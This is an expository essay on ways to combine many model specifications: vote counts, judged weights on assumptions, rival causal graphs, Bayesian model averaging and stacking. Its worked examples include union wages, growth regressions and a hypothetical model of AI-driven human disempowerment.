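A vote count leaves out the size of each effect. In a model of disempowerment, a specification in which people lose just enough influence to cross the researcher's threshold counts the same as one in which they lose all of it.

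Counting votes also ignores precision. *Why vote-counting is bad*, a section of an online textbook, describes two small studies, with 50 participants between them, that find significant effects, and a large one, with 550 participants, that finds almost no effect. A vote count favours an effect by two to one. Counting votes can also miss a real effect. In the hurricane data, Okubo found average estimates of 0.05 to 0.08 under the four causal diagrams, with standard errors of about 0.05. If the true effect were that large, most specifications would still miss significance, so the tiny share of significant results doesn't show that names have no effect.

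A count also doesn't reflect how well each model fits, because every model in a specification curve gets one vote. Okubo compared the deaths predicted by each hurricane model with the actual deaths. Models that didn't control for property damage predicted 75% to 100% of the actual total. Those that included damage and kept all the storms predicted between 3.9 and 41 times the actual total, mainly because they assigned tens of thousands of deaths to a single very destructive storm.

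### Counts of direction

Current guidance still allows a limited kind of counting. In *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for reviews of medical evidence, McKenzie and Brennan (2024) reject counts based on significance, as well as subjective rules that combine direction, significance and size. But they allow a reviewer to compare the number of results in each direction if studies report only whether the treatment did better or worse. If the treatment had no effect, the results should split about evenly, so a lopsided split is some evidence of an effect, though not of its size. In *Vote-Counting Procedures In Meta-Analysis*, Bushman and Wang (2009) recommend using vote counts alone only when no study allows an estimate of the effect's size.

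Suppose 7 of 12 independent studies favour a treatment. If the treatment had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur 77% of the time. A 95% confidence interval for the share of such studies that favour it runs from 32% to 81%. So this split would be almost no evidence for the treatment, even though it came from separate experiments.

The twelve specifications of disempowerment don't qualify even for this test. McKenzie and Brennan require each study to contribute only one result, so one model run twelve ways gets one vote. Reviewers usually justify counting directions by saying that full results are unavailable, but a researcher who ran the specifications has them. McKenzie and Brennan warn that reviewers often count votes without realising it, when they write things like "most studies found".

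### Putting the weights on assumptions

Unequal votes can work much better than equal ones if the weights are good. Suppose three independent voters are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, and the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand. The majority is right 79% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, the best voter's answer multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.9/0.1, or 9. If the other two both disagree, they divide those odds by only 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. A group that knows these accuracies should therefore always follow the best voter, and will be right 90% of the time. But if the group is mistaken about the accuracies and all three voters are right 60% of the time, following one of them will be right 60% of the time, when a majority would have been right 65% of the time.

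Nobody knows how often a specification about the future is right, so the weights have to come from judgement. Judging the assumptions works better than judging the finished specifications. Few people have an opinion about a specification that combines weak competition, irreversible delegation and a temporary need for human work, but many could say how likely it is that organisations will be unable to take back decisions they have handed to AI. If someone puts that at 0.8, a critic who knows of companies that brought outsourced work back in-house can argue for 0.6, and both can see what they disagree about. Different experts can also judge different assumptions, since a labour economist may know a lot about the need for human work and little about competition between states.

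Judging assumptions also leaves fewer numbers to defend than judging whole specifications. Ten independent yes-or-no assumptions need 10 probabilities, while the 1,024 specifications they produce need 1,023. If assumptions depend on one another, a person can give conditional probabilities. The earlier reader who arrived at 93% gave strong competition a probability of 0.9 and irreversible delegation 0.8. Suppose this reader now gives irreversible delegation a probability of 0.85 if competition is strong and 0.35 if it is weak. The overall probability of irreversible delegation is still 0.8, but the probability of disempowerment falls from 93% to 90%. The reader now has to give five numbers instead of four.

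Weights on assumptions also solve the problem of duplicates, because the mathematical forms of an option share its weight, however many forms there are.

| Version of the table | Share of cells | Equal weights on the options for each question | The reader's original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 12 cells | 58% | 58% | 93% |
| Temporary need in three forms (20 cells) | 65% | 58% | 93% |
| Permanent need in three forms (20 cells) | 45% | 58% | 93% |

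Someone still has to decide which options are versions of the same assumption. Merging "absent" and "temporary" lowers the equal-weight result to 50%, but the reader who assigned a probability of 0.2 to the permanent need gets 93% whether or not the two are merged.

### Rival causal graphs

Okubo applies a similar idea to statistical analyses where researchers disagree about which variables to control for. The researcher first states the effect to estimate, then draws a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, for each serious position in the dispute. For each graph, a mechanical rule identifies the sets of control variables that would isolate the effect if the graph were right. A permitted set contains no variable that lies on a causal path from the supposed cause to the outcome, or that results from something on such a path. It must also block every other path that could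 connect the supposed cause and the outcome.

Each graph gets a weight, equal by default, which is then split equally among the specifications it permits, so permitting more specifications does not give a graph more influence. A specification that several graphs permit receives a share from each. For the hurricanes, one graph permits 144 specifications and another only 24, so counting one vote for each specification a graph permits would give the first graph six times the influence of the second.

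Okubo's most interesting application is the union wage premium, the extra pay that workers get from a union job. Researchers have long disagreed about whether to control for occupation and industry. If workers first choose an occupation and industry, some of which are unionised, then occupation and industry affect both union status and pay, and a researcher should control for them. But if a union job shapes which occupation and industry a worker ends up in, controlling for them removes part of the effect. A smaller dispute is about whether being married is partly a result of stable, well-paid work. Combining the two positions in each dispute gives four graphs. Okubo adds two more, in which either occupation or industry comes before union status and the other comes after it.

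One of the two data sets covers 595 heads of household in the United States in 1982, some with wages set by a union contract. Okubo ran 768 specifications, and 22% of them gave a negative union wage premium. A common measure of robustness divides the average estimate by a standard error that includes both sampling error and the spread across specifications. Here that ratio was 1.05, well below the conventional threshold of 2, so the premium looks fragile.

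But the six graphs permit only 16 of the 768 specifications, and all 16 give a positive and statistically significant premium. Many of the excluded specifications control for features of the job but not for schooling, which is a common cause of union status and wages in every graph. The average premium is about 11% in the graphs where occupation and industry come before union status, and about 7% in those where they come after it. Across all six graphs the average ranges from 6.8% to 11.2%, so any weighted average of the six results must also fall in that range. The remaining disagreement is mostly about occupation, and running more specifications on the same data can't resolve it.

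A seventh graph limits this conclusion. In it, a worker's earlier occupation affects both union status and pay, and union status then affects the worker's later occupation. The data for a single year record only the later occupation, so no set of controls isolates the effect and the graph yields no estimate. Okubo leaves it out of the average, rescales the other weights and says so. A reader who thinks this graph has a 40% chance of being right has only 60% credence in the six graphs that give positive results. The other 40% is like the catch-all in a model of disempowerment, because the family produces no estimate for it.

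Pooled results can also overstate an effect. In a 1985 survey of 534 workers, all 768 specifications gave a positive and significant premium, with an average of about 28%. Of those specifications, 96% are not permitted by any graph. When Okubo kept every worker in the sample, the permitted specifications gave an average premium of about 22% to 24%, depending on the graph.

### Checking the judgement against an experiment

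A randomised experiment also measured the effect of the job training programme, so the specifications can be checked against its result. The experiment found a gain of $1,794 a year, with a 95% interval from $554 to $3,035. Okubo's 1,296 non-experimental specifications give an average loss of $124. Okubo considers two graphs defensible, and both require controlling for what people earned in 1975, before the programme. The specifications they permit give average gains of $967 and $1,003. With a method designed to measure the effect on the people who took part, the averages rise to $1,331 and $1,405. A third graph, which Okubo includes only as a stress test, also permits 12 specifications that leave out 1975 earnings. All 12 give estimates below the experiment's interval.

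Judgement clearly did better than pooling here, but this is only one case. Okubo also drew the graphs long after the experimental result was known, so the test would be more convincing if someone had chosen them beforehand.

Simulations also show how judgement can fail. In one, the true effect is 0.5 and four candidate graphs give average estimates of 0.50, 0.39, 0.20 and 0.09. The pooled family looks robust, since every estimate is positive and nearly all are significant. Weighting the four graphs equally gives an average of 0.30, which isn't the right answer under any of them. Weighting between graphs only helps if the right graph gets most of the weight, so Okubo prefers to report each graph's results separately. In a similar simulation, Okubo left the true graph off the list, and nothing in the estimates from the other three showed that it was missing.

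### When experts disagree about the weights

Okubo recommends asking the colleague most likely to dispute a finding to draw the graph under which the finding fails. Every disputed arrow needs either a citation for the mechanism or an explicit argument for including it as a hypothetical. The researcher can register the graphs before estimating anything. Okubo drew the union graphs without a panel and calls an independent elicitation "the natural test of the protocol".

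For the model of disempowerment, a researcher could ask each expert separately for the probability of each assumption, and their reasons, before showing them any results. The experts will probably disagree. Suppose their probabilities range from 0.6 to 0.9 for strong competition, from 0.3 to 0.8 for irreversible delegation and from 0.2 to 0.6 for a permanent need for human work. If the three assumptions are independent, the probability of disempowerment rises with the first two numbers and falls with the third. It ranges from 40% (with 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6) to 93% (with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2).

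This range is wide, and the panel can't even say that disempowerment is more likely than not. But the researcher can find out which disagreement contributes most to it:

| Question on which the experts agree | Agreed probability | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40% to 93% |
| Strong competition | 0.75 | 47% to 88% |
| Permanent need for human work | 0.4 | 50% to 88% |
| Irreversible delegation | 0.55 | 53% to 86% |

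Agreement about delegation would narrow the range most, so the experts should probably discuss that first. An average of their credences would not have shown which disagreement matters most. Each end of the range may combine answers from different experts, so the range can be wider than the range of the experts' own conclusions.

Okubo varies the weights in a similar way to see how much of the spread in the estimates comes from differences between graphs. With equal weights, this fraction is 95% for the 1982 union data. Okubo then draws 10,000 random sets of weights and searches for the lowest and highest values possible when every graph keeps at least 5% of the weight. The fraction stays between 90% and 96%. Without a minimum, it could fall to zero, because one graph could have all the weight, leaving no differences between graphs to measure.

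Unlike the average estimate, this fraction can change when someone pads the set of specifications. In one of Okubo's examples, the specifications under one graph give estimates of −1 and 1, and those under another give 0 and 2. Differences between the graphs account for 20% of the variance. Adding two specifications to each graph that repeat its average estimate leaves both averages unchanged but raises the fraction to 33%.

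### Are judged weights too subjective?

A researcher can choose weights that give a preferred answer, and we have already seen that there is a set of weights for almost any answer. Equal weights seem to avoid this because everybody can see that the researcher didn't adjust them.

Equal weights are also a judgement. If the researcher writes the temporary need option in three forms, counting each form equally raises the option's probability from 33% to 60%, and nobody has given a reason for either number. A researcher who wants a particular answer can keep the weights equal and add rows to the table that support it. This is harder to notice than a suspicious weight of 0.8, which has to appear in the paper.

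Sociologists have also argued about weighting, as Okubo recounts. Slez objected in 2019 that giving every model in a family equal weight treats them all as equally credible and so overstates the uncertainty. Slez wanted to weight the models by how well they fit the data. Young replied that this amounts to choosing a model, since one model received 94% of the weight in Slez's own example, and that researchers should exclude bad controls when they first choose the family. Neither considered that the models might be estimating different effects, a problem that Okubo's graphs help with.

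Judged weights are better than equal ones when people know something about the assumptions and state their reasons. If nobody knows anything useful about an assumption, a weight of 0.7 is no better founded than 0.5, and reporting the results for each option separately would be more honest. Publishing the weights before running the model, and letting readers enter their own, makes it harder to tune the weights towards a preferred result.

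Some choices remain arbitrary even then. Nobody can defend 0.80 over 0.75 with much confidence. Okubo divides each graph's weight equally among its specifications, which is another equal-weights rule, though it matters little for union wages because each graph's estimates are so close together. The list of graphs is also a choice, and Okubo treats two graphs as the same if they permit exactly the same specifications. But merging them while keeping equal weights would halve their combined influence relative to the others, even if they represent different theories that both deserve to be taken seriously.

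## What does Bayesian model averaging deliver?

When researchers have data that their specifications predict differently, they can use that data, along with judgement, to set the weights. Bayesian model averaging starts with a probability for each model, raises or lowers it according to how well the model predicted the data, and averages the models' predictions using the updated probabilities as weights. A model in this literature is usually a specification with unknown numbers, called parameters, which researchers estimate from the data.

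Write πᵢ for the prior probability of model i, which is its probability before the data come in, and mᵢ for its marginal likelihood. The weight of model i is its posterior probability, meaning its probability given the data:

wᵢ = πᵢmᵢ / (π₁m₁ + π₂m₂ + … + πₙmₙ)

The averaged prediction is then

P(outcome | data) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where pᵢ is the probability of the outcome under model i once researchers have used the data to estimate its parameters. Steel (2017), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, derives both formulas from Bayes' theorem. The second one is the law of total probability again, without the catch-all.

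A model's marginal likelihood is the probability of the observed data under that model, averaged over the prior distribution of its parameters. Suppose four organisations have tried to take back decisions from AI, and three of them failed. Under the "irreversible" model, between 50% and 100% of such attempts fail, and every rate in that range is equally plausible. The probability of exactly three failures in four attempts is 42% if the failure rate is 75%, and 17% if it is 95%. Averaged over the whole range, it is 32.5%. Under the "reversible" model, every failure rate between 0% and 50% is equally plausible, and the average is 7.5%. If the two models have equal prior probabilities, the irreversible model's posterior probability is 32.5 / (32.5 + 7.5), or 81%.

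Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of the marginal likelihood. If this logarithm is 2 higher for model A than for model B, the data are e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable under A as under B. With equal priors, A gets 7.4/8.4 of the weight, or 88%.

### Copies and dilution priors

If someone adds an exact copy of B and gives all three models equal priors, A's weight drops to 7.4/9.4, or 79%. With eight versions of B it drops to 48%, although A still predicted the data 7.4 times better than each of them. So duplicates in the list distort Bayesian weights, as they do a plain count.

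George (2010), in *Dilution Priors*, recommends making similar models share prior probability. If A has a prior of 1/2 and the two versions of B have 1/4 each, A's weight stays at 88%. Adding a model to the list doesn't change the others' marginal likelihoods, so any correction for duplicates has to come from the priors.

George's main example is a set of regressions that could include any combination of several variables. The first variable is unrelated to the others, and the others are so similar that any one can stand in for the rest. In effect there are only four models: one with no variables, one with the first variable, one with any of the similar variables, and one with both kinds. A sensible prior gives each of these a probability of 1/4. With ten variables there are 1,024 regressions, and equal priors would give the regression with only the first variable a probability of about 0.1%.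 Adding more of the similar variables would bring this probability arbitrarily close to zero, even if the first variable was the only one that mattered.

George suggests several ways to construct such priors. The simplest makes each model's prior proportional to the sum of its distances from all the other models. Three equally distant models get 1/3 each. If two of them become identical, those two get 1/4 each and the third gets 1/2. In longer lists, this rule only partly corrects for duplicates. If one of three equally distant models is copied, the total prior for that model and its copy is 2/5, up from 1/3 before the copy was added, compared with 1/2 under equal priors. George describes these constructions as first ideas that need more work, and warns against using them to compare two particular models, since the relative strength of two models shouldn't depend on whether a third is on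 the list.

### The vote count as a special case

Suppose n models have equal priors of 1/n and the same marginal likelihood m. Each model's posterior weight is then (m/n) / (n × m/n) = 1/n, and if every model gives a definite yes or no, the averaged probability equals the share of models that predict the outcome. In this case, Bayesian model averaging adds no information. A researcher could apply it to the twelve-cell table without any data that discriminate between the cells and report a "posterior probability of disempowerment" of 58%, which would only be the share of cells that predict disempowerment.

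Models of disempowerment are often close to this situation, because specifications that differ only about the coming decades give the same probability to everything recorded so far. Some data could still help with some questions. For instance, the record of the four organisations is evidence about delegation. Updating on it gives the six irreversible cells 81% of the weight and the six reversible cells 19%. Disempowerment occurs in five of the irreversible cells and two of the reversible ones, so its probability rises from 58% to 74%.

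The other two questions keep their equal weights from the original table because the data provide no evidence about them. Within each group of six cells, the method still just counts how many cells predict the outcome. If the researcher models the temporary need for human work in three forms and gives all 20 cells equal prior weight, the 74% becomes 81%.

### From counts to weights in growth economics

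Economists who study growth moved from counting regressions to weighting them in the late 1990s and early 2000s. They wanted to know which features of a country go with faster growth, but they couldn't determine from theory which variables to include in the same regression. About 60 variables had proved significant in at least one regression. In 1992 Levine and Renelt applied a strict test that almost no variable passed, since a variable failed if its coefficient changed sign or became insignificant in even one regression.

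Sala-i-Martin (1997), in *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions* ("Two Million" in the shorter journal version), thought the test was at fault, since almost any variable will fail it if someone runs enough regressions. Every regression included income, life expectancy and primary school enrolment in 1960, plus the variable under test and three others from a pool of 58, which made 30,856 regressions for each variable. Of the 59 variables, only the fraction of the population that is Confucian passed the strict test, and it mostly identified the fast-growing economies of East Asia.

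Sala-i-Martin therefore looked at all the regressions for each variable. One column of the results gives the percentage of regressions in which the variable was significant, which is a vote count. Another gives a score between 0.5 and 1 for how far the estimates lie on one side of zero, averaged over the regressions with weights proportional to their likelihoods. A score of 1 means the sign is certain. Of the 59 variables, 21 scored above 0.95.

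| Variable | Regressions in which it was significant | Score with equal weights | Score with likelihood weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of law | 92% | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Revolutions and coups | 2.8% | 0.696 | 0.995 |
| Size of the financial sector (liquid liabilities) | 69% | 0.962 | 0.735 |

The count and the weighted results usually agreed, but for some variables they were nearly opposite. Revolutions and coups were insignificant in 97% of the regressions, yet scored 0.995 with weighting because one regression, or a small group, fitted so much better than the others that it received almost all the weight. Sala-i-Martin warned that a good fit can be spurious, for example when growth influences the variable meant to explain it. In that case the equal-weight average may be better.

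Sala-i-Martin, Doppelhofer and Miller (2004), in *Determinants of Long-Term Growth*, put the weights on a firmer Bayesian footing. They considered every combination of 67 variables for 88 countries, which makes about 1.5 × 10²⁰ regressions, and sampled roughly 89 million of them. The weight of regression j is proportional to

πⱼ × T^(−kⱼ/2) × SSEⱼ^(−T/2)

where T is the number of countries, kⱼ is the number of variables in the regression, and SSEⱼ is the variation in growth that the regression leaves unexplained. The middle factor penalises long regressions. The weights of 1997 had no such penalty, so Sala-i-Martin had compared only regressions of the same length.

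Sala-i-Martin and colleagues rejected equal priors for the regressions. There are far more ways to choose 33 variables out of 67 than to choose seven, so equal priors would put more than 99% of the prior probability on regressions with at least 25 variables. Few economists believe the right regression is that long. The researchers instead assumed that about seven variables belong, which gives each variable a prior probability of 7/67, or 10.4%, of being included. Under this prior, an extra variable has to reduce the unexplained variation by about 9.5% for the longer regression to get as much weight as the shorter one.

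A variable's posterior inclusion probability is the total weight of the regressions that contain it. The data raised this probability above its prior value of 10.4% for 18 variables, which did not include revolutions and coups. Sala-i-Martin and colleagues call the 18 significant, though any rise above the prior qualifies, a lower standard than the word suggests. The evidence was strongest for the price of investment goods, primary schooling and initial income.

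Averaging has an advantage over choosing one favourite regression. Steel describes influential papers that each considered few rival theories. Some concluded that institutions were the only robust cause of development, and another that trade mattered most. Later studies that averaged over a wider set of models found roles for institutions, trade and geography. The posterior probability doesn't always concentrate on a single regression. Steel and Ley (1999), in *We Just Averaged over Two Trillion Cross-Country Growth Regressions*, found that it was spread over many models, and their predictions for data left out of the fitting supported averaging.

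Ciccone and Jarociński showed in 2010 that inclusion probabilities were also sensitive to differences between editions of the Penn World Table, a standard source of national income data. Bruns and Ioannidis (2019) attribute this to the priors on the regression coefficients, which made the conclusions depend on minor revisions of the data. Under the 2004 formula, a small revision can have a large effect. With 88 countries, the formula raises each regression's unexplained variation to the power of −44, so a revision that lowers one regression's unexplained variation by 2% relative to another's multiplies the odds in its favor by 2.4.

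### Should good fit earn more weight?

The sociologists Slez and Young disagreed about this kind of weighting. Slez (2019), in *The Difference Between Instability and Uncertainty*, used simulations and real data to argue that equal weights usually give worse estimates than weights based on fit. The 94% weight on one model, which Young complained about, isn't necessarily a mistake. Sometimes one model really is much better, and when there is only one alternative with the same prior, a model gets 94% of the weight if its log marginal likelihood is just 2.75 units higher.

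Young's more serious objection is that weighting by fit systematically leaves out important controls. A control can be essential for removing bias and still add almost nothing to the fit. For this reason, Young (2019), in *The Difference Between Causal Analysis and Predictive Models*, calls weighting by fit "deeply flawed" for estimating causal effects, while accepting that it may be reasonable for prediction.

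Suppose, for example, that a treatment and a confounder each raise the outcome by 0.2 standard deviations per standard deviation, and that the correlation between them is 0.9. A regression with both gives the correct treatment effect, 0.2. A regression without the confounder gives 0.38, because its coefficient for the treatment includes most of the confounder's effect. It leaves only 0.9% more variation unexplained. If 88 observations match these values exactly, the 2004 formula with equal priors gives the biased regression 86% of the weight. The averaged estimate is about 0.36, nearly twice the true effect.

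With 1,000 observations, the correct regression would get 73% of the weight, and more data would raise this share. So with enough data the method can identify the correct regression if it is on the list, but someone who trusts the weights in a small sample may be badly misled. Controls that come after the treatment or the outcome cause the opposite problem, because they can improve the fit while adding bias.

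In *Weighting the Multiverse*, Young and Cumberworth (2025) later compared several weighting methods on data about air pollution near schools and pupils' learning. They write that weighting models by their probability of being true is "harder than it sounds" and recommend uniform weights as a transparent default.

Young's objection is weaker for disempowerment than for union wages or air pollution, because whether disempowerment will happen is a question of prediction. But there are no past cases to measure a model's fit against.

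### Priors for the parameters

The weights depend on two sets of priors, one for the models and one for the parameters inside each model. Suppose the researcher defines "irreversible" more narrowly, so that between 90% and 100% of attempts to take back decisions fail. The average probability of three failures in four attempts then falls from 32.5% to 16%, and the irreversible model's weight falls from 81% to 68%. The data are the same, and both definitions are reasonable.

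This effect can be much larger when a parameter has no natural limits. For example, suppose an estimate lies 2.5 standard errors above zero, and we compare a model in which the true effect is exactly zero with one in which it can have any size. The second model needs a prior for the size of the effect, usually a bell curve centred on zero. If the two models have equal prior probabilities, the results are as follows.

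| Width of the bell curve (standard deviation, in standard errors) | Weight of the model with an effect | That model's estimate of the effect (in standard errors) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 2.40 |
| 50 | 31% | 2.50 |
| 500 | 4% | 2.50 |

A wider curve hardly changes the estimate, but it lowers the model's marginal likelihood by moving prior probability to enormous effects that the data rule out. Someone who chooses a very wide curve to be neutral therefore favours the model with no effect. Steel notes that posterior model probabilities are typically quite sensitive to such choices, whereas estimates within a model are usually much more robust. More data doesn't remove this sensitivity.

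Sala-i-Martin and colleagues point out that making the priors infinitely wide does not solve the problem, because the odds between two regressions of different lengths can then approach different values depending on how one takes the limit. They use an approximation that holds for many fairly wide priors when the data are very informative. *Joint Specification of Model Space and Parameter Space Prior Distributions* (2012) instead proposes choosing the width that seems right for the parameters and then adjusting the models' prior probabilities to compensate. This makes the dependence on width explicit, but the researcher still has to choose the baseline probabilities.

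### When every model on the list is false

Posterior weights sum to one, so they measure each model's probability on the assumption that one model on the list is true. They don't show whether that assumption is reasonable. Model A gets 88% of the weight whether the two log marginal likelihoods are −100 and −102 or −1,000 and −1,002. In the second case both models may have predicted the data terribly. A researcher might then want to raise the probability of the catch-all hypothesis that no model on the list is true, but the formula can't do this, because the catch-all gives no definite probability to the data and so has no marginal likelihood.

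Steel accepts that economists can almost never list the true model, and prefers to treat the prior as a belief about which models will be useful proxies for reality. On this view, averaging can still predict better than any one model, since a mixture of false models may approximate the truth better than its members do. But *Holes in Bayesian Statistics* (2020) explains that Bayesian model averaging often ends up picking a single model as the data accumulate, which is inappropriate if none of them is correct.

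Bayesian model averaging often gives most of the weight to one of two equally bad models. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) explains why with a simple pair of models, one that gives an event a probability of 0.8 and one that gives it 0.2. If the event is heads and the coin is fair, both models are wrong by the same amount. Each head multiplies the odds of the first model by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. If the models start with equal weight, then after 52 heads and 48 tails the odds are 4⁴, or 256 to 1, and the first model has 99.6% of the weight.

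With equal priors, 100 tosses of a fair coin give one of the two models more than 99% of the weight in 76% of cases. With 10,000 tosses, this happens in 98% of cases. Chance determines which model it is. The averaged prediction for the next toss is therefore usually close to either 80% or 20%, when the correct answer is 50%. Equal weights would have given 50%, but only because these two models' errors happen to cancel.

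Biologists have met this problem when reconstructing evolutionary trees from genetic data. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, argue that Bayesian model selection produces spurious posterior probabilities for such trees, with high confidence in one model even when the competing models are almost equally wrong. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents the same overconfidence in prominent studies in macroeconomics and neuroscience, where one model received nearly all the probability although other measures of fit did not differ much between models. It can also happen with models written by AI. Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, found that one program received at least 99.8% of the weight in each of three tasks.

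The growth formula shows why large data sets make this worse. If two regressions have equally many variables and one leaves 5% less variation unexplained, the odds in its favour are about 10 to 1 with 88 observations. With ten times as many observations and the same 5% difference, they are about 6 billion to 1. Such odds are appropriate if one regression is exactly right, but if both are rough approximations, a 5% difference in fit is weak grounds for ignoring one of them.

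### Whose posterior probability is it?

Bayesian model averaging produces a real posterior probability for someone who holds the priors it uses for the models and their parameters, and who is sure that exactly one model on the list is true. Anyone else can accept the calculation without adopting the result as their own probability.

The models also have to exclude one another. Sala-i-Martin and colleagues note that theories of growth don't, since education and financial development might both matter. The regressions do, because each one sets the coefficients on the variables it leaves out to exactly zero. But an economist who thinks that every variable has at least a tiny effect believes only the regression that includes them all, so for this economist the weights on the other regressions can't literally be probabilities that those regressions are true.

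The twelve cells fit the requirements better. The record of the four organisations, with three failures and one success, favours irreversible delegation by 4.3 to 1. The two readers who earlier arrived at credences of 93% and 21% can each combine this record with their own priors. The first reader's probability of irreversible delegation then rises from 80% to 95%, and the second's from 20% to 52%.

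| Prior probabilities | Disempowerment before the data | Disempowerment after the data |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all twelve cells | 58% | 74% |
| First reader | 93% | 97% |
| Second reader | 21% | 36% |

Both readers updated correctly on the same evidence but still disagree, mostly about competition and the need for human work. The 74% applies to someone who started with equal probabilities for all the cells and has no doubts about the model. Someone who started with the same probabilities but still puts 30% on the catch-all after seeing the data can only place the probability between 52% and 82%.

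## What does stacking deliver?

Bayesian model averaging weights models by their probability of being true, which makes little sense if all of them are false. Stacking has a different aim. It chooses the weights that make the combined prediction score best on data the models haven't seen. Statisticians developed the method in the 1990s to combine single-number predictions. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, extended it to whole probability distributions and recommend it for combining models that researchers have fitted separately. It works as follows:

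1. Leave out one observation and fit every model to the rest of the data.
2. Record the probability that each model gives to the missing observation. Then put it back, leave out the next one, and continue through the whole data set.
3. Choose the weights w₁ to wₙ, none negative and all summing to one, that maximise the sum over all observations j of log(w₁p₁ⱼ + w₂p₂ⱼ + … + wₙpₙⱼ). Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that model i gave to observation j without having seen it.
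4. Fit every model to all the data and average the predictions with these weights.

The expression in brackets is the probability the mixture gave to what happened, and its logarithm is called the log score. The best possible log score is 0, for an outcome predicted with certainty. The score falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so confident mistakes lower it sharply. For continuous quantities such as temperature, probability densities replace probabilities. Refitting every model once per observation is slow, so Yao and colleagues estimate the left-out predictions from a single fit and refit only where that estimate is unreliable.

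### Two wrong models

Suppose model A always gives an event a 90% chance and model B always gives it 30%. The event occurs in 6 of 10 trials. Neither model learns from data, so leaving out a trial doesn't change their predictions. Only model A rates the event as more likely than not, so half the models predict it.

Bayesian averaging with equal priors weights each model in proportion to the probability it assigned to the whole sequence. This is 0.9⁶ × 0.1⁴, or about 0.000053, for A and 0.3⁶ × 0.7⁴, or about 0.000175, for B. A therefore gets 23% of the weight and B gets 77%, and the averaged prediction for the next trial is 44%. With ten times as much data, if the event occurs in 60 of 100 trials, the odds in favour of B rise from 3.3:1 to about 150,000:1, and the prediction falls to 30%, further from the observed frequency of 60%.

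For stacking, let w be the weight on A. The mixture then gives the event a probability of q = 0.9w + 0.3(1 − w), and the total log score is 6 log q + 4 log(1 − q). The score is highest at q = 0.6, so each model gets half the weight and the prediction is 60%. With 60 events in 100 trials, the total is ten times as large, so the best weights stay the same.

| Method | 6 events in 10 | 60 events in 100 | 6 in 10, with a copy of B added |
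|---|---|---|---|
| Share of models that call the event likely | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| Average with equal weights | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Bayesian model averaging with equal priors | 44% | 30% | 38% |
| Stacking | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Equal weights also give 60% in the first two columns, but only by coincidence. If the event had occurred in 4 of 10 trials, equal weights would still give 60%, while stacking would give A one sixth of the weight and predict 40%. But stacking can't go outside the range of the models' predictions. If the event had occurred in 1 of 10 trials, B would get all the weight and the prediction would be 30%.

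Bayesian averaging multiplies each model's probabilities over all the trials and then averages across models, as if a single model had produced the whole sequence. Stacking averages across models for each trial first and then combines the trials. Stacking can therefore give weight to A for the trials where the event occurs and to B for the trials where it doesn't.

### Copies and near-copies

When someone adds a copy of B, the two versions share B's half of the weight. Any split between them gives the same prediction.

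Yao and colleagues show the same thing with bell curves. Their data come from a curve centred on 3.4, and the eight candidate models are curves of the same width centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. As data accumulate, Bayesian averaging converges on the curve at 3, while stacking keeps a mixture. The researchers also fixed the sample at 15 observations and added more and more copies of the curve at 4 to the candidates. The Bayesian predictions got worse, while the stacked ones changed only by numerical noise. Stacking doesn't recover the true curve either, because a mixture of curves centred on 3 and 4 is wider than the true one.

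A tutorial for Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian statistics, compares four models using real data on the energy content of milk in 17 primate species. A method that scores each model separately gives the best model 96% of the weight. Replacing a weak model with ten copies of itself lowers this to 85%. Stacking gives the best model 99% of the weight in both cases.

Stacking corrects for copies using only the models' predictions. The dilution priors of the previous section also correct for copies, but someone first has to decide how similar the models are.

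### What a weight measures

A stacking weight is not the probability that a model is true. To see this, add a third model, C, to the example of A and B. C starts with every frequency of the event equally plausible and learns from the trials. After seeing nine of the ten trials, it gives a left-out event a probability of 6/11, or 55%, and a left-out non-event 4/11, or 36%. (If C had seen all ten, these would be 58% and 42%, which is why the score has to use left-out data.)

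C has the best total score, −7.7, against −8.7 for B and −9.8 for A. But an equal mixture of A and B scores −6.7, and adding any of C would lower that score, so stacking gives C no weight. Yet if the trials are independent and the chance of the event never changes, C is the only model that can learn the true chance. Bayesian averaging does much better here. With equal priors, it gives C 65% of the weight after 10 trials and almost all of it after 100.

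The Stan tutorial contains a similar case, about the number of tools in ten Pacific island societies. The full model uses population, contact with other islands and the interaction between the two. A second model leaves out the interaction, and a third uses population alone. The full model predicts left-out societies better than the population-only model does (a total log score of −41.1 against −42.5), yet its stacking weight is zero and the population-only model's is 20%. The other 80% goes to the second model, whose predictions are nearly the same as the full model's.

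A model's stacking weight sometimes approximates a probability. In *Bayesian hierarchical stacking*, Yao, Pirš and colleagues (2021) prove that if the best model for each outcome usually predicts it much better than the others do, a model's weight is close to the probability that it will best predict a new outcome. In one of their examples, a model that is best for 75% of outcomes gets a weight of 75.5%. They compare this to plurality voting, with each outcome in effect casting one vote for the model that predicted it best. In a specification count, the votes come from the researcher's list of models instead of from observed outcomes. The approximation is worse when the models overlap. Model A is better in 60% of the trials but has a weight of 50%, and in another example from the paper, a model that is best for a quarter of outcomes has a weight of zero.

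In the invented record of four organisations that tried to take back decisions from AI, Bayesian averaging gave the "irreversible" model 81% of the weight. Stacking on the same four attempts gives it 80%, but the numbers are close only by accident. Someone with the right priors can use the 81% as the probability that delegation is irreversible, whereas the 80% is only the model's share of the mixture that would best predict whether another such attempt fails.

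### Models written by a language model

Researchers have recently applied stacking to models that AI systems write. *Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) proposed that a user describe a problem in ordinary words and have a language model write many statistical programs for it. The method averages the programs' predictions with Bayesian weights. A program's prior probability is how often the language model would write it, so the language model's tendencies become part of the prior.

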